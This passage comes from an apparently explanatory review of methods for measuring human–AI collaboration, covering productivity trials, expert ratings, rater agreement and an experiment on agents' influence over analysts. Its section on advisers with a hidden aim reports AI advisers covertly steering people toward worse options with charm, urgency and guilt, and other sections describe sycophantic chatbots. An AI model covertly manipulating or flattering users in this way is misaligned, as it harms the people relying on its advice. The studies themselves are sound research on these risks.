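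METR considers its estimates a likely lower bound on the time saved, because the missing people and tasks were probably those with the most to gain. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) used the published data to explore how large the bias might be. The saving was 6% overall, 12% on tasks where developers had expected AI to save at least an hour, and 5% on the others. This is consistent with developers withholding the tasks where AI would have helped most. TFD calculated that the saving would be 20% if half the tasks and half the developers were missing and had gains near the top of the observed range. This is a rough scenario, because nobody has data on the missing tasks, and AI may have saved far more time on them than on any task in the trial.

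The first trial may have had a milder form of the same problem. The participant who warned against citing it for long also withheld important or daunting tasks that they did not want to do without AI, and large, open-ended ones that were harder to define. The true slowdown may therefore have been smaller than 19%.

### Giving everyone AI

One way to avoid refusals is to let everyone use AI and vary which model they get. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot that did this in late 2026. METR randomly assigned participants to Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5 and gave them eight hours of active working time to speed up a program for training a language model. Those with Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to reach the result that those with Opus 4.6 reached in eight, making them about 1.8 times as fast.

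Everyone in the pilot had the same task, so participants couldn't withhold the tasks that AI would help with most. But the pilot compares a newer model with an older one, so it can't show how much either helps compared with working without AI. It also covers only one task, which had a clear score to improve, and the gain may differ for other kinds of programming.

### Estimating without a control group

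Researchers can also avoid randomisation by using records of what people produced. Thomas Kwa of METR did this in a July 2026 note, *Because 8 ≈ e², Anthropic's researcher uplift is plausibly >2x*. Anthropic, which develops Claude, had reported that its contributors were each adding eight times as much code per day to its projects as in 2021–2024. Kwa asked how much more research this implied.

Researchers do more than write code, so eight times the code does not mean eight times the research. Kwa begins with a standard formula from economics:

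research output = code^β × other work^(1 − β)

Here β is the share of time researchers spent coding before AI. If code increases by a factor of *M* and other work stays the same, research output increases by a factor of *M*^β. With *M* = 8 and β = 0.5, that factor is √8, or about 2.8.

This formula assumes a particular degree to which code can replace other kinds of work. Kwa tried a range of alternatives, and most gave results between 2.75 and 2.91. If code is a poor replacement, researchers will shift their time away from coding, so they could produce eight times as much code only if AI made coding enormously faster, which would free a lot of time for other things. If code is a good replacement, they will spend nearly all their time coding, and a smaller speedup is enough to explain the extra code. These effects nearly cancel when the increase in code is close to e², or about 7.4, which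 explains the note's title.

Other assumptions matter much more. Kwa sets β at 0.5 because that was roughly the median of what people considered reasonable when asked. If researchers spent only a third of their time coding, the same formula would give a factor of 2.

The estimate also assumes that a line of code is worth as much as before. In METR's first trial, developers who could use AI wrote between 1.2 and 2.6 times as many lines, with a central estimate of 1.83. If code at Anthropic has become longer to the same degree, the real increase is 8 / 1.83, or about 4.4 times, and research output rises by a factor of 2.1, or 1.6 if the coding share is one third. The formula also assumes that researchers spend their time wherever it helps research most, but they may be writing code that nobody needs, perhaps because coding with AI is fun.

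Kwa's preferred estimate is about 2.5, and colleagues at METR disagree with it. The calculation is useful because its assumptions are explicit, but it relies on assumptions about much of what a control group would measure. Randomly assigning some researchers to work without AI would show what they produce over the same months, though someone would still have to judge how valuable the research was.

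METR later obtained much better access to Anthropic. Its staff spent 11 weeks between August and October 2026 examining internal performance data, staffing figures and employee surveys, and interviewed about 15 employees. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) reports that METR estimated Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and tentatively attributed about 80% of the acceleration to help from AI. The estimated speedup ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks. METR discloses in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, so outsiders cannot check its reasoning. The assessment also concerns a whole company's progress, which depends on computing power and staff as well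 as on how well each researcher works with AI.

### The missing model-alone arm

METR's two trials measure augmentation but not synergy, because nobody had the AI do the same tasks alone. Suppose a developer needs 120 minutes alone and 100 minutes with AI. The trials would record a 17% time saving even if an agent could have produced equally good code alone in 15 minutes, which would mean the developer's involvement slowed the work down. They would record the same saving if the agent would have failed without the developer.

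The trials also measure the effect of having access to AI, which is slightly different from the effect of working with it. In the first trial, developers did not use AI in about 16% of the AI-allowed tasks whose recordings the researchers checked.

Without a model-alone score, we can't tell whether the developers and the model had comparable skill. Becker and colleagues had preliminary evidence that agents using Claude 3.7 Sonnet could often write the core of a solution for some of the same projects, but the agents typically left out documentation or tests, or broke the project's style rules. By the standards of these projects, the developers were probably stronger in early 2025. Agents have improved so much since then that this tells us little about who would be stronger now.

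A fair model-alone arm would put the agent's code through the same review as the developers' code and count the time people spend reviewing and correcting it. In a March 2026 study included in METR's *Notes*, project maintainers would have rejected about half of the recent agents' code that had passed the automatic tests of SWE-bench Verified, a programming benchmark. Scoring the agent by automatic tests alone would therefore make it look too strong, and could make a successful collaboration look like a failure.

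### Running trials while models and users change

Researchers outside METR have also found such trials hard to run. *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance* (Paskov, Wei and colleagues, 2026) draws on interviews with 16 people who had run or were running experiments on how AI affects human performance, in fields such as biosecurity, education and software. The interviews took place in July and August 2025, before METR published its second trial. Most interviewees worked in the United States, and only one was from an AI company.

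A company can change a language model during a trial without telling anyone. One interviewee preparing a cybersecurity study found that a model had started refusing requests it had previously accepted, and that the earlier version was no longer available. If this happens during a three-month trial, the first and last participants use different versions. Researchers can still estimate the average effect of access over those months if the change affects everyone equally, but they cannot attribute the effect to one version.

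The no-AI condition is hard to define now that ordinary software contains AI. In METR's first trial, developers in that condition could use search engines, some of which rely on AI. Participants can also cheat more easily than in a drug trial, since anyone can open a chatbot. METR found three violations in 54 screen recordings. Because participants know whether they have AI, their expectations can also affect how they work.

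Users also get better with practice. One interviewee expected complete novices to gain little from AI at first, but thought they might succeed after six months of learning. A trial measures people at one stage of that learning, which adds to Berger and colleagues' argument that short experiments underrate human–AI pairs. Learning also makes trials harder to compare over time, because both the model and its users may have improved. Researchers can rerun a benchmark when a new model appears, but they need new participants to repeat a trial.

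The interviewees suggested several remedies. Model developers could keep a fixed version available until a trial ends, though by then the results may apply to an outdated product. Researchers could test participants' skill with AI beforehand and randomise within each skill level. After the trial, they could also let participants admit to breaking the rules without penalty, and exclude the data from those who did.

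Another suggestion was to use the gradual release of new products, since companies often cannot give a new tool to everyone at once. If the order of access is unrelated to who the users are, those still waiting can serve as a comparison group. This would avoid the refusals that undermined METR's second trial, because nobody has to give up a tool they already use. But people waiting for a new AI tool will often be using an older one, so the comparison may measure only the improvement from one tool to the next, as METR's pilot with two models did.

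## Expert ratings of the model and of the finished work

Researchers often ask skilled people to judge proofs, reports and product ideas, because such work seldom comes with an answer key and the time it takes does not show how good it is. In some studies, the person who worked with the model rates it as a partner. In others, outside experts rate the finished work without knowing how it was made. Outside experts have less at stake than collaborators, who are judging something they took part in, but they see only the result and not the process behind it.

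### Mathematicians rating three chat models

*Evaluating language models for mathematics through interactions* (Collins, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) introduces CheckMate, a website where people work with a language model and then rate each of its replies. The study ran for two and a half weeks in April 2023 and used 54 undergraduate-level theorems, nine from each of six areas, including topology and number theory.

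The participants were unpaid volunteers, ranging from undergraduates to professors of mathematics. The researchers also invited machine learning students with some mathematical training. The researchers received 25 entries containing 261 exchanges with a model. The website did not record identities, so some people may have submitted more than one entry.

Participants first stated how confident they were that they could prove a theorem alone. They then asked a model for help, with a limit of 20 exchanges, before moving on to a different theorem with the next model. The three models, InstructGPT, ChatGPT and GPT-4, came in random order, and participants did not know which one they were using. After each conversation, they scored every reply on two scales, which Collins and colleagues describe in the 2023 preprint.

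| Score | Mathematical correctness | Helpfulness to someone solving the problem |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | No mathematical content | Actively harmful |
| 1 | Completely wrong or nonsensical | Very harmful |
| 2 | Several critical errors | Somewhat harmful |
| 3 | A critical error or several small ones | Unlikely to help or hurt |
| 4 | Minor errors, but mostly correct | Somewhat helpful |
| 5 | One or two minor errors, almost entirely correct | Very helpful |
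| 6 | Completely correct | Definitely helpful |

The correctness and helpfulness scores had a correlation of 0.83, so correctness accounted for about 69% of the variation in helpfulness. The real relationship may be weaker, because the same person gave both scores at the same time, and their general impression could have influenced both.

Some replies scored very differently for correctness and helpfulness. One GPT-4 reply got 2 for correctness and 4 for helpfulness. It was full of errors, but it had the outline of a correct proof and named the theorem the proof needed. Other replies were completely correct but scored only 3 for helpfulness, for example because they were long-winded.

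The averages for number theory show a similar gap. InstructGPT and GPT-4 scored almost the same for correctness (3.16 and 3.15), but GPT-4 scored 3.54 for helpfulness and InstructGPT only 2.21. Each average covers just five theorems, so the difference in helpfulness could be due to chance. Participants may also have found GPT-4's mistakes easier to work with, or been impressed by its better prose.

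Participants also ranked the three models as mathematical assistants. GPT-4 came first most often and never came last. This ranking is now only of historical interest, since it comes from about 15 complete responses and all three models are long out of date. The comments of three experts who tested GPT-4 at length are also only of historical interest. William Hart, a number theorist, found that GPT-4 was often limited by its poor school algebra. Timothy Gowers, a Fields Medalist, found that it would present a mathematical example first and then defend it with an obviously flawed argument. Comments like these describe the kind of mistake a model makes, which a score from 0 to 6 cannot do.

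The helpfulness scale is also limited because participants who already knew how to prove a theorem had to imagine being an undergraduate seeing it for the first time, so their scores were predictions of how helpful someone else would find the model. Nobody tested whether undergraduates, or the participants themselves, proved more theorems with a model than without one. CheckMate therefore measures neither augmentation nor synergy. It recorded the participants' confidence and their level of formal mathematics education, but not how well they did without a model.

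### Advisers with a hidden aim

A helpfulness rating is useful only if it falls when the help is bad. *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (Sabour, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested this in an extreme case, using AI advisers designed to mislead people. The 233 participants were not experts.

Each participant considered three decisions, which were either financial, such as which fitness tracker to buy, or emotional, such as how to handle a fight with a close friend. Every decision had four options, which the researchers had designed so that one was best. Participants rated the options, discussed them with an AI adviser and rated them again.

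The researchers randomly assigned each participant to one of three advisers. The neutral adviser had instructions to serve the user. The second had a hidden aim of getting the user to prefer a particular worse option. The third had the same aim and a list of psychological tactics, such as charm, urgency and guilt.

| Decisions and adviser | Switched to a worse option | Called the adviser helpful | Mentioned a possible ulterior motive |
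|---|---|---|---|
| Financial, neutral | 28.3% | 97.5% | 0% |
| Financial, hidden aim | 61.4% | 86.8% | 13.2% |
| Financial, hidden aim and tactics | 59.6% | 78.9% | 28.9% |
| Emotional, neutral | 12.8% | 87.1% | 2.5% |
| Emotional, hidden aim | 42.3% | 86.4% | 8.1% |
| Emotional, hidden aim and tactics | 41.5% | 75.6% | 9.7% |

In the emotional scenarios, the adviser's hidden aim more than tripled the rate of switching to a worse option, but about the same share of people called either adviser helpful. In the financial scenarios, helpfulness ratings fell, but most people still called the adviser with the hidden aim helpful. The psychological tactics did not lead more people to switch, and they seem to have made participants more suspicious, at least about financial decisions.

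PNAS published the experiment on 14 September 2026 as *Human preferences are susceptible to covertly misaligned AI advice*. Nonalgorithmic's *The AI steered them wrong and they still called it helpful* (2026), a commentary by Azra Bihorac, gives the published results. The hidden aim multiplied people's odds of preferring a worse option by five to eight. The largest shifts were 38 percentage points for financial decisions and 20 for emotional ones. The helpfulness figures are almost identical to those in the preprint. The switching rates are less certain, because the preprint's abstract gives 35.8% for the neutral financial adviser and its results section gives 28.3%. The gap between the advisers is large with either figure.

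Nonalgorithmic describes a scoring rule that gave the adviser 100 points if the user ended up with the target option, 50 for any other option worse than the best, and none for the best. Each adviser had the user's personality profile, but its instructions contained no elaborate plan. The conversations lasted at least ten turns.

All the decisions were hypothetical, and people might be more careful with their own money or friendships. The researchers also decided which option was best, and that judgment is more debatable for a quarrel than for a fitness tracker. Experts might notice bad advice in their own field because they can check it against what they know. But experts often consult a model about something they do not know, and then they may be little better than these participants at noticing bad advice.

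### Other reasons to like a partner

People can also rate a partner highly for reasons unrelated to the quality of its help, such as flattery. Scientific American's *AI chatbots are suck-ups, and that may be affecting your relationships* reports on a study in which chatbots were 49% more likely than humans to affirm a user's point of view. People liked these chatbots, but the advice could leave them more convinced that they were right and less willing to apologise.

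People who rate an adviser highly do not necessarily follow its advice. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (Maier, Wong and colleagues, 2026), participants decided on a donation after talking to a chatbot, talking to another person or getting no advice. They found the chatbots more rational, trustworthy and convincing than the human advisers, but also more sycophantic (inclined to flatter or agree). Donations did not differ between the three groups. This does not contradict the experiment on hidden aims, where the decisions involved no real money and the researchers had instructed the advisers to steer people.

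The gap in skill between the partners may also affect ratings. *Human–AI collaboration* (2026) describes an experiment in which people played a decision-making task with various AI partners. A partner's productivity did not strongly predict how much people liked it. People tended to prefer partners that performed about as well as they did, and they minded falling behind the AI more than getting ahead of it. The task was more like a game than expert work, so the result may not apply to experts. If it does, experts might rate a model of comparable skill above a stronger one that would help them produce better work.

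Collaborators can also misjudge the effect of a tool they know well, as the developers in METR's study did when they believed AI had saved them time. Collaborators' ratings are still good evidence of whether people will want to keep using a model, but someone has to judge the work itself to find out whether it has improved.

### Judging the work without knowing who made it

Outside judges should not know which work involved AI, because knowing alone can change their verdict. In *Advice quality and source disclosure shape trust in AI-generated ethical advice* (2026), people preferred GPT-4's advice in 47% of ethical dilemmas when they knew its source and in 53.7% when they did not.

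*The Cybernetic Teammate* (Dell'Acqua, Ayoubi and colleagues, 2026) reports a field experiment at Procter & Gamble that used blind ratings. Between May and July 2024, 791 employees each spent a day developing ideas for their own part of the business, such as new products or packaging. They had worked at the company for more than ten years on average, and managers would see the best proposals.

The researchers randomly assigned people to work alone or with a colleague, and with or without AI. Each pair had one person from research and development and one from the commercial side. The AI was a chat tool based on GPT-4, or on GPT-4o in the July sessions. People who had the tool got an hour of training on it.

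Experts with backgrounds in business and technology scored the overall quality of each solution from 1 to 10, without knowing who had submitted it or under which condition. On average, more than three experts independently scored each solution. The table shows the results in units of the standard deviation of scores among individuals without AI. The 95% intervals are calculated from the published standard errors.

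| Condition | Solutions | Quality compared with individuals without AI | 95% interval | Share in the top 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Individual without AI | 154 | 0 | | 5.8% |
| Pair without AI | 115 | +0.24 | 0.01 to 0.48 | 9.5% |
| Individual with AI | 155 | +0.37 | 0.17 to 0.58 | 7.7% |
| Pair with AI | 126 | +0.39 | 0.15 to 0.63 | 15.0% |

If scores follow a bell curve, a gain of 0.37 standard deviations means that the average individual with AI scored higher than about 64% of individuals without it.

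The human pairs help in judging the size of the 0.37 gain from AI. An experienced colleague from another department added about 0.24 on the same task, scored the same way. The pairs also provide a check on the ratings, because ratings that missed the benefit of a colleague might be too crude to detect the benefit of AI. The difference between an individual with AI and a pair without it was 0.13, with an interval of roughly −0.09 to 0.35. One person with AI therefore did about as well as two people without it, using half the staff time.

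Because the experiment tested AI and a colleague both separately and together, it can also show whether they contribute different things. If their contributions added up, a pair with AI would score about 0.62 (0.24 + 0.37, before rounding). The actual score was 0.39, which suggests that the contributions partly overlapped. Dell'Acqua and colleagues estimate that about 60% of the individual's gain from AI came from functions that a colleague would otherwise provide. They call this estimate indicative, but even that may be too strong, because the standard errors are large enough that the whole gap between 0.62 and 0.39 could be due to chance.

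Pairs with AI were the most likely to produce a solution in the top 10%. They were significantly more likely to do so than individuals without AI, but not significantly more likely than pairs without AI. This gives a company that mainly wants a few outstanding ideas some reason to keep assigning two people to a task, though the evidence is not strong.

The value of a colleague also seemed to depend on what the colleague knew. People who did not regularly develop products gained almost nothing from working with each other (0.02, though this estimate is very imprecise), but gained 0.32 from working alone with AI.

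The experiment did not include AI working alone, so it cannot measure synergy. This is a serious gap because many participants kept more than three quarters of the AI's sentences in their final solutions, and the AI might have produced work of similar quality by itself. The human benchmark may also be low, since the pairs were mostly strangers who worked together online for a single day. Four of the authors work at Procter & Gamble, which also gave money to the Harvard institute where other authors are based.

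### What blind judges could still see

The judges did not see names or conditions, but they could have guessed from a solution's length who had used AI, or been impressed by the extra detail. Individuals with AI wrote about 890 words on average, and those without it about 380. *The Cybernetic Teammate* reports several checks on this. Among people without AI, longer solutions did not score higher. Correcting for typing errors made little difference. The AI groups were also ahead when participants had only listed five initial ideas. This last check is the most convincing because there was less room for polish at that stage, but none of the checks rules out that judges simply liked the AI's style.

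The overall score also hides some differences. The judges rated solutions made with AI as more novel, but their feasibility ratings did not differ significantly. The solutions made with AI were also more similar to each other in meaning, which matters to a company that wants many different ideas. A judge who scores solutions one at a time will not notice this similarity.

People with AI were 9.2 percentage points less likely to expect their solution to be in the top 10%, even though the judges scored their work higher. Their lower confidence was not necessarily a mistake, because nobody knew about the other conditions and people with AI may have assumed that all their competitors had it too. They also felt more enthusiastic after the task.

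AI users may also have been worse at choosing among their own ideas. Pairs without AI picked the best of their five about 50% of the time, compared with about 37% for the AI groups and 20% for a random choice. This may be because the AI praised whatever its users proposed, or because AI users felt less ownership of ideas it had helped write. The ideas they chose were still better on average, because their ideas were better to begin with.

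### How to measure agreement between raters

An expert's score depends on the expert as well as on the work, so researchers often have several people rate the same things and check how well they agree. Counting how often they agree can be misleading, because some agreement happens by chance. If two mathematicians each judge the same 100 proofs and each call 90 of them valid, they would agree on about 82 on average even if both picked the 90 at random.

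| | Second rater: valid | Second rater: flawed |
|---|---|---|
| First rater: valid | 70 | 10 |
| First rater: flawed | 10 | 10 |

They agree on 80 of the 100 proofs, which sounds good. But each of them calls 80% of the proofs valid. If they had handed out verdicts at random at that rate, they would have agreed on 68% (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2). Cohen's kappa, a common measure of agreement, corrects for this:

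κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Here κ is (0.80 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68), or about 0.38. A value of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance. The low value reflects real disagreement about which proofs were flawed, since at least one rater found a flaw in 30 proofs but both did so in only 10 of them.

Scores from 1 to 10 need a measure of agreement that treats a 7 and an 8 as much closer than a 2 and a 9. Researchers often use the intraclass correlation, which estimates how much of the variation in scores comes from real differences between the pieces of work. Ordinary correlation is not enough, because it is perfect even when one rater always scores two points lower than the other.

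Averaging several raters reduces the influence of any one of them. If *r* is the intraclass correlation for a single rater, the reliability of the average of *k* raters is

reliability = *kr* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*)

With *r* = 0.4, one rater is not very reliable, but the average of three has a reliability of 0.67.

The main text of *The Cybernetic Teammate* does not report how well its judges agreed. Random disagreement affects all conditions alike, so it would not have created a false benefit from AI. It would make scores vary more, which would make gains measured in standard deviations look smaller. If the reliability was 0.67, for example, the measured gain of 0.37 standard deviations would correspond to a true gain of about 0.45. Bias is a greater danger, because judges who all favour fluent prose will err in the same direction even though they agree closely.

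### Errors that all the raters miss

The same problem arises with mistakes. Suppose each of three raters misses 30% of the flawed proofs. If their misses are independent, all three will overlook only 2.7% of the flawed proofs. If they all miss the same ones, all three will overlook 30%, and their perfect agreement will make the result look reliable.

Raters who are no more skilled than the author are especially likely to miss the same mistakes the author missed. People who make a false step in a proof usually believe it is right, and a rater with the same training may believe it for the same reason. This is a problem for any study of partners with comparable skill that draws its raters from the same group as the human partners, because the raters may catch careless slips but miss mistakes that come from not knowing enough.

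In the CheckMate study, Collins and colleagues found cases in which people with little confidence that they could prove a theorem alone gave a wrong reply full marks for correctness. In one case, the model gave the wrong degree for a polynomial and based its argument on that error. The researchers do not report how common such cases were.

Participants also missed errors for reasons other than lack of knowledge. One admitted to often being too lazy to check a long reply, and noticed a false formula only when reviewing the conversation at the end. Another compared the task to marking homework, which is easy when everything is right or everything is wrong but harder when valid arguments surround a mistake.

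Experts can overlook an error because they know the subject well. Two of the 54 theorems in CheckMate contained mistakes, which the researchers learned of after the study began and knowingly left in. Experienced participants tended to rely on the correct version they remembered, and behaved no differently on these two problems than on the others. A rater who knows how a proof should go may likewise correct a flawed step without noticing.

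Collins and colleagues asked only the people in the conversation for ratings. In the 2023 preprint, they suggest that outside experts also rate the same conversations. This would help if those experts could solve the problems themselves. In mathematics, a proof assistant, a program that checks every step of a proof written in a formal language, can settle whether the proof is correct. People would then only need to judge whether the proof establishes the intended theorem and whether it is useful.

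In other fields, researchers can plant errors to estimate what share of errors raters miss. If raters find 14 of 20 planted errors, they probably miss about 30% of other errors that are equally hard to spot. Researchers can only plant errors they know about, so this method is least informative about mistakes that nobody involved would recognise.

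## Analysts whose agent was assigned opinions at random

Many questions in expert work have more than one defensible answer. For example, an analyst studying whether an advisory service makes farms more productive must choose between measuring harvest per hectare and harvest per dollar of costs. Since neither choice is wrong, accuracy cannot show whether the analyst or a model made it. Reliance patterns cannot show this either, because they can only be judged against a right answer, and helpfulness ratings only record what the analyst thought of the help.

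How often an analyst and a model agree doesn't show how much the model influenced the analyst. If the model suggests harvest per hectare and the analyst uses it, the analyst may have followed the suggestion or may have intended to use that measure all along. In *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin avoided this problem by choosing the model's suggestions at random.

### The farm advisory task

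Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts' judgment calls* announced the trial in October 2026. The participants were 50 professional analysts who practised causal inference, the use of statistics to work out what caused an outcome. They worked with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, running Claude Opus 4.8.

The client was a fictional farming cooperative that subsidised an advisory service for its members. As lead analyst, each participant had to estimate how much the service raised productivity, then recommend extending it to all farms or ending it. The cooperative's board wanted a gain of about 3% to 4%, according to 凤凰网's *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026), a Chinese news report. Farms had chosen whether to use the service, so those that did may have been better run from the start.

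Participants had to make four analytical decisions before the recommendation. *AI advice and expert judgment* (Turner, 2026) reproduces the options from Anthropic's diagram of the design.

| Decision | One option | The other option |
|---|---|---|
| Measure of productivity | Crop yield per hectare | Yield per operating cost |
| Method of comparison | Compare levels of productivity, adjusting for differences between farms | Compare changes in productivity over time (difference-in-differences) |
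| Farms the estimate covers | All members | Enrolled farms only |
| Weighting | Every farm counts equally | Farms count in proportion to production |
| Recommendation | Extend the service | End it |

For each participant and each decision, a coin flip determined which option the agent would favour. According to KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026), a German trade report, the agent had hidden instructions to argue for its assigned option honestly, without falsifying data, and to change its position if the data clearly contradicted it. Participants did not know about the coin flips.

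### How the coin flip reveals influence

Because of the coin flip, analysts whose agent favours option A are on average just like those whose agent favours option B. If the two groups choose differently, the agent's opinion is the reason:

influence = share choosing A when the agent favours A − share choosing A when the agent favours B

Suppose, with invented numbers, that 90% of analysts choose yield per hectare when the agent favours it, and 40% choose it when the agent favours yield per cost. The agent's influence is then 50 percentage points. An experiment in which the agent always favoured yield per hectare would find 90% agreement, but it could not show that 40% of analysts would choose that measure even against the agent's advice.

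If the coin lands on each side equally often, there is a simple link between influence and how often people follow the agent:

share of decisions that follow the agent = (1 + influence) / 2

In the example, this is 75%. With no influence at all, it would be 50%.

Participants in the trial followed the agent in 86% of the analytical decisions, which corresponds to an influence of 72 points. If nobody chose an option just to defy the agent, the coin flip determined 72% of these decisions. In the other 28%, participants would have chosen the same option whichever one the agent favored, and they matched the agent half the time by chance.

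The 72 points are the difference between analysts whose agents favoured opposite options, so the effect of adding one opinionated agent would be smaller. If analysts without an agent split evenly between two options, an agent that favoured one option would raise that option's share from 50% to 86%, a change of 36 points.

### From the analysis to the recommendation

Herdağdelen and colleagues preregistered four estimates, although some participants had already begun by then. In the table, *p* is the probability of seeing an effect at least this large if the agent's opinion made no difference.

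| Outcome | Effect of the agent's opinion (points) | *p* |
|---|---|---|
| Choice in the four analytical decisions | +72 | < 0.001 |
| Final recommendation | +17 | 0.069 |
| Recommendation that conflicts with the participant's own estimate | +23 | 0.110 |
| Switching after taking a side | +53 | < 0.001 |

The agent's opinion about the recommendation had a much weaker effect than its opinions about the analysis, and that effect could be due to chance. It may have been weaker because participants could compare their estimate of the gain with the 3% to 4% the board wanted, and so decide what to recommend without relying on the agent.

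But the agent had already influenced the choices behind that estimate. Suppose the service raises yield per hectare by 5% and yield per dollar of costs by 2%. A participant who accepts the agent's choice of measure will reach the recommendation that follows from it, even if the agent never mentions that recommendation. In an exploratory analysis, Herdağdelen and colleagues predicted 82% of the recommendations from the sides assigned to the agent on the four analytical decisions. Always guessing the more common recommendation would have been right 61% of the time. The difference is only about ten people, and exploratory analyses of small samples can pick up chance patterns, but the mechanism is plausible.

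KIberblick reports that participants who had taken a side before the agent disagreed with them switched in 60% of cases. That is 53 points more than when the agent agreed, which implies a rate of about 7% with an agreeing agent. But in 77% of decisions, the agent stated its side before the participant took one. With 50 participants making four decisions each, participants already had a position in at most about 46 decisions, and the agent would have disagreed in only about half of those. The 60% therefore probably comes from a couple of dozen cases.

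### What the analysts said about their choices

Afterwards, participants remembered most of their decisions correctly, and 52% rated the recommendation as more their own than the agent's. When they explained their choices, 77% repeated at least one of the agent's arguments, sometimes almost word for word, but only 15% mentioned the agent. None suspected that someone had set the agent's opinions in advance. Participants who followed the agent on every decision were as confident in their recommendation as everyone else.

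The analysts' silence about the agent is weaker evidence of self-deception than it may seem. Someone asked to justify a statistical method normally gives the reasons for it, and those reasons are just as good if they came from someone else. An analyst who had learned the same argument from a colleague might not have mentioned the colleague either. But the answers do show that a reader of the final report could not have told how much of the analysis depended on the agent.

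People can also be wrong about what influenced them when no AI is involved. The Transmitter, a neuroscience news site, describes an experiment in which researchers gave estate agents and students property listings with altered asking prices. The agents had seven to nine years of experience on average, but the asking price influenced them as much as it did the students. The students admitted this, while the agents largely denied it and credited the property's features and their professional judgment.

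### Deference, persuasion or indifference

The analysts clearly deferred, if deference means adopting the agent's preference whether or not it is right. It is less clear whether this did any harm. In the experiment that Nonalgorithmic describes, people who followed the advisers with a hidden aim made a mistake, because the promoted options were worse by design. Anthropic's analysts chose between two acceptable options, so no single choice counts as an error.

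The harm could instead come from many people using the same agent. Without an assigned side, the agent chose the same five options in 91% of runs, so two such runs would both choose that set about 83% of the time (0.91 × 0.91). Two analysts who picked all five options by coin flip would match once in 32 times. Real analysts don't choose at random, but they do differ. When several teams reach different conclusions from the same data, readers learn that the result depends on debatable choices. If every team follows the same agent, readers lose that warning. 凤凰网 reports that the researchers fear this kind of false consensus, including in reviews of AI safety.

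A more charitable explanation is that the agent persuaded people with good arguments. Participants knew the statistical methods but were new to farming, so it was reasonable for them to change their minds after hearing a sound argument. But the agent rarely explained why a competent analyst might prefer the other option, and in 39% of decisions participants neither took a side nor asked about alternatives. Someone who hears only one of two good arguments may be persuaded reasonably and still end up with a view that depends on which opinion the agent was randomly assigned. The agent was also instructed to hold its position unless the data clearly contradicted it, whereas two equal colleagues would normally both give way sometimes.

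Participants may also not have cared which option they used. If both were acceptable, accepting the agent's suggestion saved time and lost them nothing. This fits the many decisions in which participants had no position when the agent gave its opinion. It fits less well when participants had taken a side and then abandoned it, although they may have held their view only weakly. Even if they were indifferent between the options, they had reason to care about the result, because a series of small choices could determine whether the cooperative kept the service.

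Herdağdelen and colleagues do not claim to know whether participants were persuaded or just went along. A further trial could help by having some agents state a preference without giving reasons. If a bare preference influenced people as much as an argued one, persuasion would explain little. The same trial could test two measures the researchers suggest for protecting independent judgment. Other agents could present the best case for both options, and participants could record their own view, and how strongly they held it, before the agent spoke.

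### Fewer errors and faster work

The agent seems to have helped a lot with the technical work. According to 凤凰网, 55% of the analyses done without AI had serious flaws in method or code, compared with 6% of those done with it. The median time fell from 90 minutes to 65.

The comparison with people who worked without AI is much less secure than the one between the agent's assigned opinions. The coin flips determined only what the agent favoured, and all 50 participants in the trial had an agent. 凤凰网 does not report how many people worked without AI or how the researchers chose them. If they were less experienced or less motivated than the participants, the figures exaggerate the benefit. The figures also measure only augmentation, since they do not include the error rate of the agent working alone.

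If the improvement is real, it may partly explain why people followed the agent so readily. An analyst who has just watched the agent write correct code for an hour has good reason to trust its next piece of code. That trust may carry over to the choice between yield per hectare and yield per cost, where the agent's technical skill gives it no special authority. It is also unclear what comparable skill would mean for choices like these, because neither partner can score higher than the other.

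### How far the result applies

Fifty people are enough to establish an effect of 72 points. Research experience, education, self-rated expertise and trust in AI did not reliably reduce the agent's influence, but in a group this small, only a large difference between, say, novices and veterans would have been detectable. Nearly a third of the participants had two years of professional experience or less, so the trial is weaker evidence about senior experts than its headline suggests.

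The analysts might also have been more careful with a real client. They had about an hour, the data were synthetic, and their recommendation would not affect any farm. An expert on agricultural productivity might have had firm views on how to measure it before opening Claude Code.

The agent's instructions probably also increased its influence. An ordinary agent may mention both options or apply one without comment. The latter could be harder to notice than a choice the agent argues for, but the trial did not test this.

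Seventeen participants had started before the researchers registered their analysis plan. Registration is meant to stop researchers from looking at the data and then picking the analysis with the most striking result. Registering late hardly matters for the result on analytical decisions, because no reasonable choice of method would produce a 72-point effect if there were no real one. It matters more for the borderline result on the recommendation.

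### Professionals thinking aloud

Another study from October 2026, *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work* (Ma, Koedinger and colleagues), looked at who was doing the thinking when people worked with an AI agent. Twenty employees of a large technology company did a data-analysis task with the agent while saying aloud what they were thinking. Only five were data scientists, and the rest were designers, product managers and software engineers.

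The task came from a hiring test for data scientists. Participants had 30 minutes to build a model that predicts which employees will leave a company. The data did not record who had left, so they first had to construct a substitute for that information. When the researchers gave the agent only the brief, it built the substitute from certain variables and then used the same variables to predict it. For example, an analyst might label everyone who attends few meetings as likely to leave, and then "predict" departures from the number of meetings. The resulting model looks about 90% accurate, but that figure doesn't measure how well it predicts who leaves. This mistake, called label leakage, gave the study a specific wrong answer to look for, which Anthropic's trial lacked.

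Two researchers rated how much each participant left to the agent. Participants who delegated more tended to finish more of the task (correlation 0.59) and understand the result less (−0.73). Two designers handed in complete work but could not answer any of the questions about how their model worked. One data scientist answered all of them but completed only an eighth of the task.

Ma and colleagues state in their abstract that people who delegated more were also more likely to produce invalid solutions, but their detailed results support this only weakly. Participants who left model-building to the agent scored 52% for validity, compared with 62% for those who steered it closely, and they report no statistically significant link between delegation and validity. The scores are also hard to compare because someone who never trained a model could not make the mistakes that come with training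 one. Of the 15 people who did train a model, 11 had label leakage in theirs, and none of those 11 noticed. This happened to four of the six people who rated themselves as having more data-science expertise and seven of the nine who rated themselves as having less.

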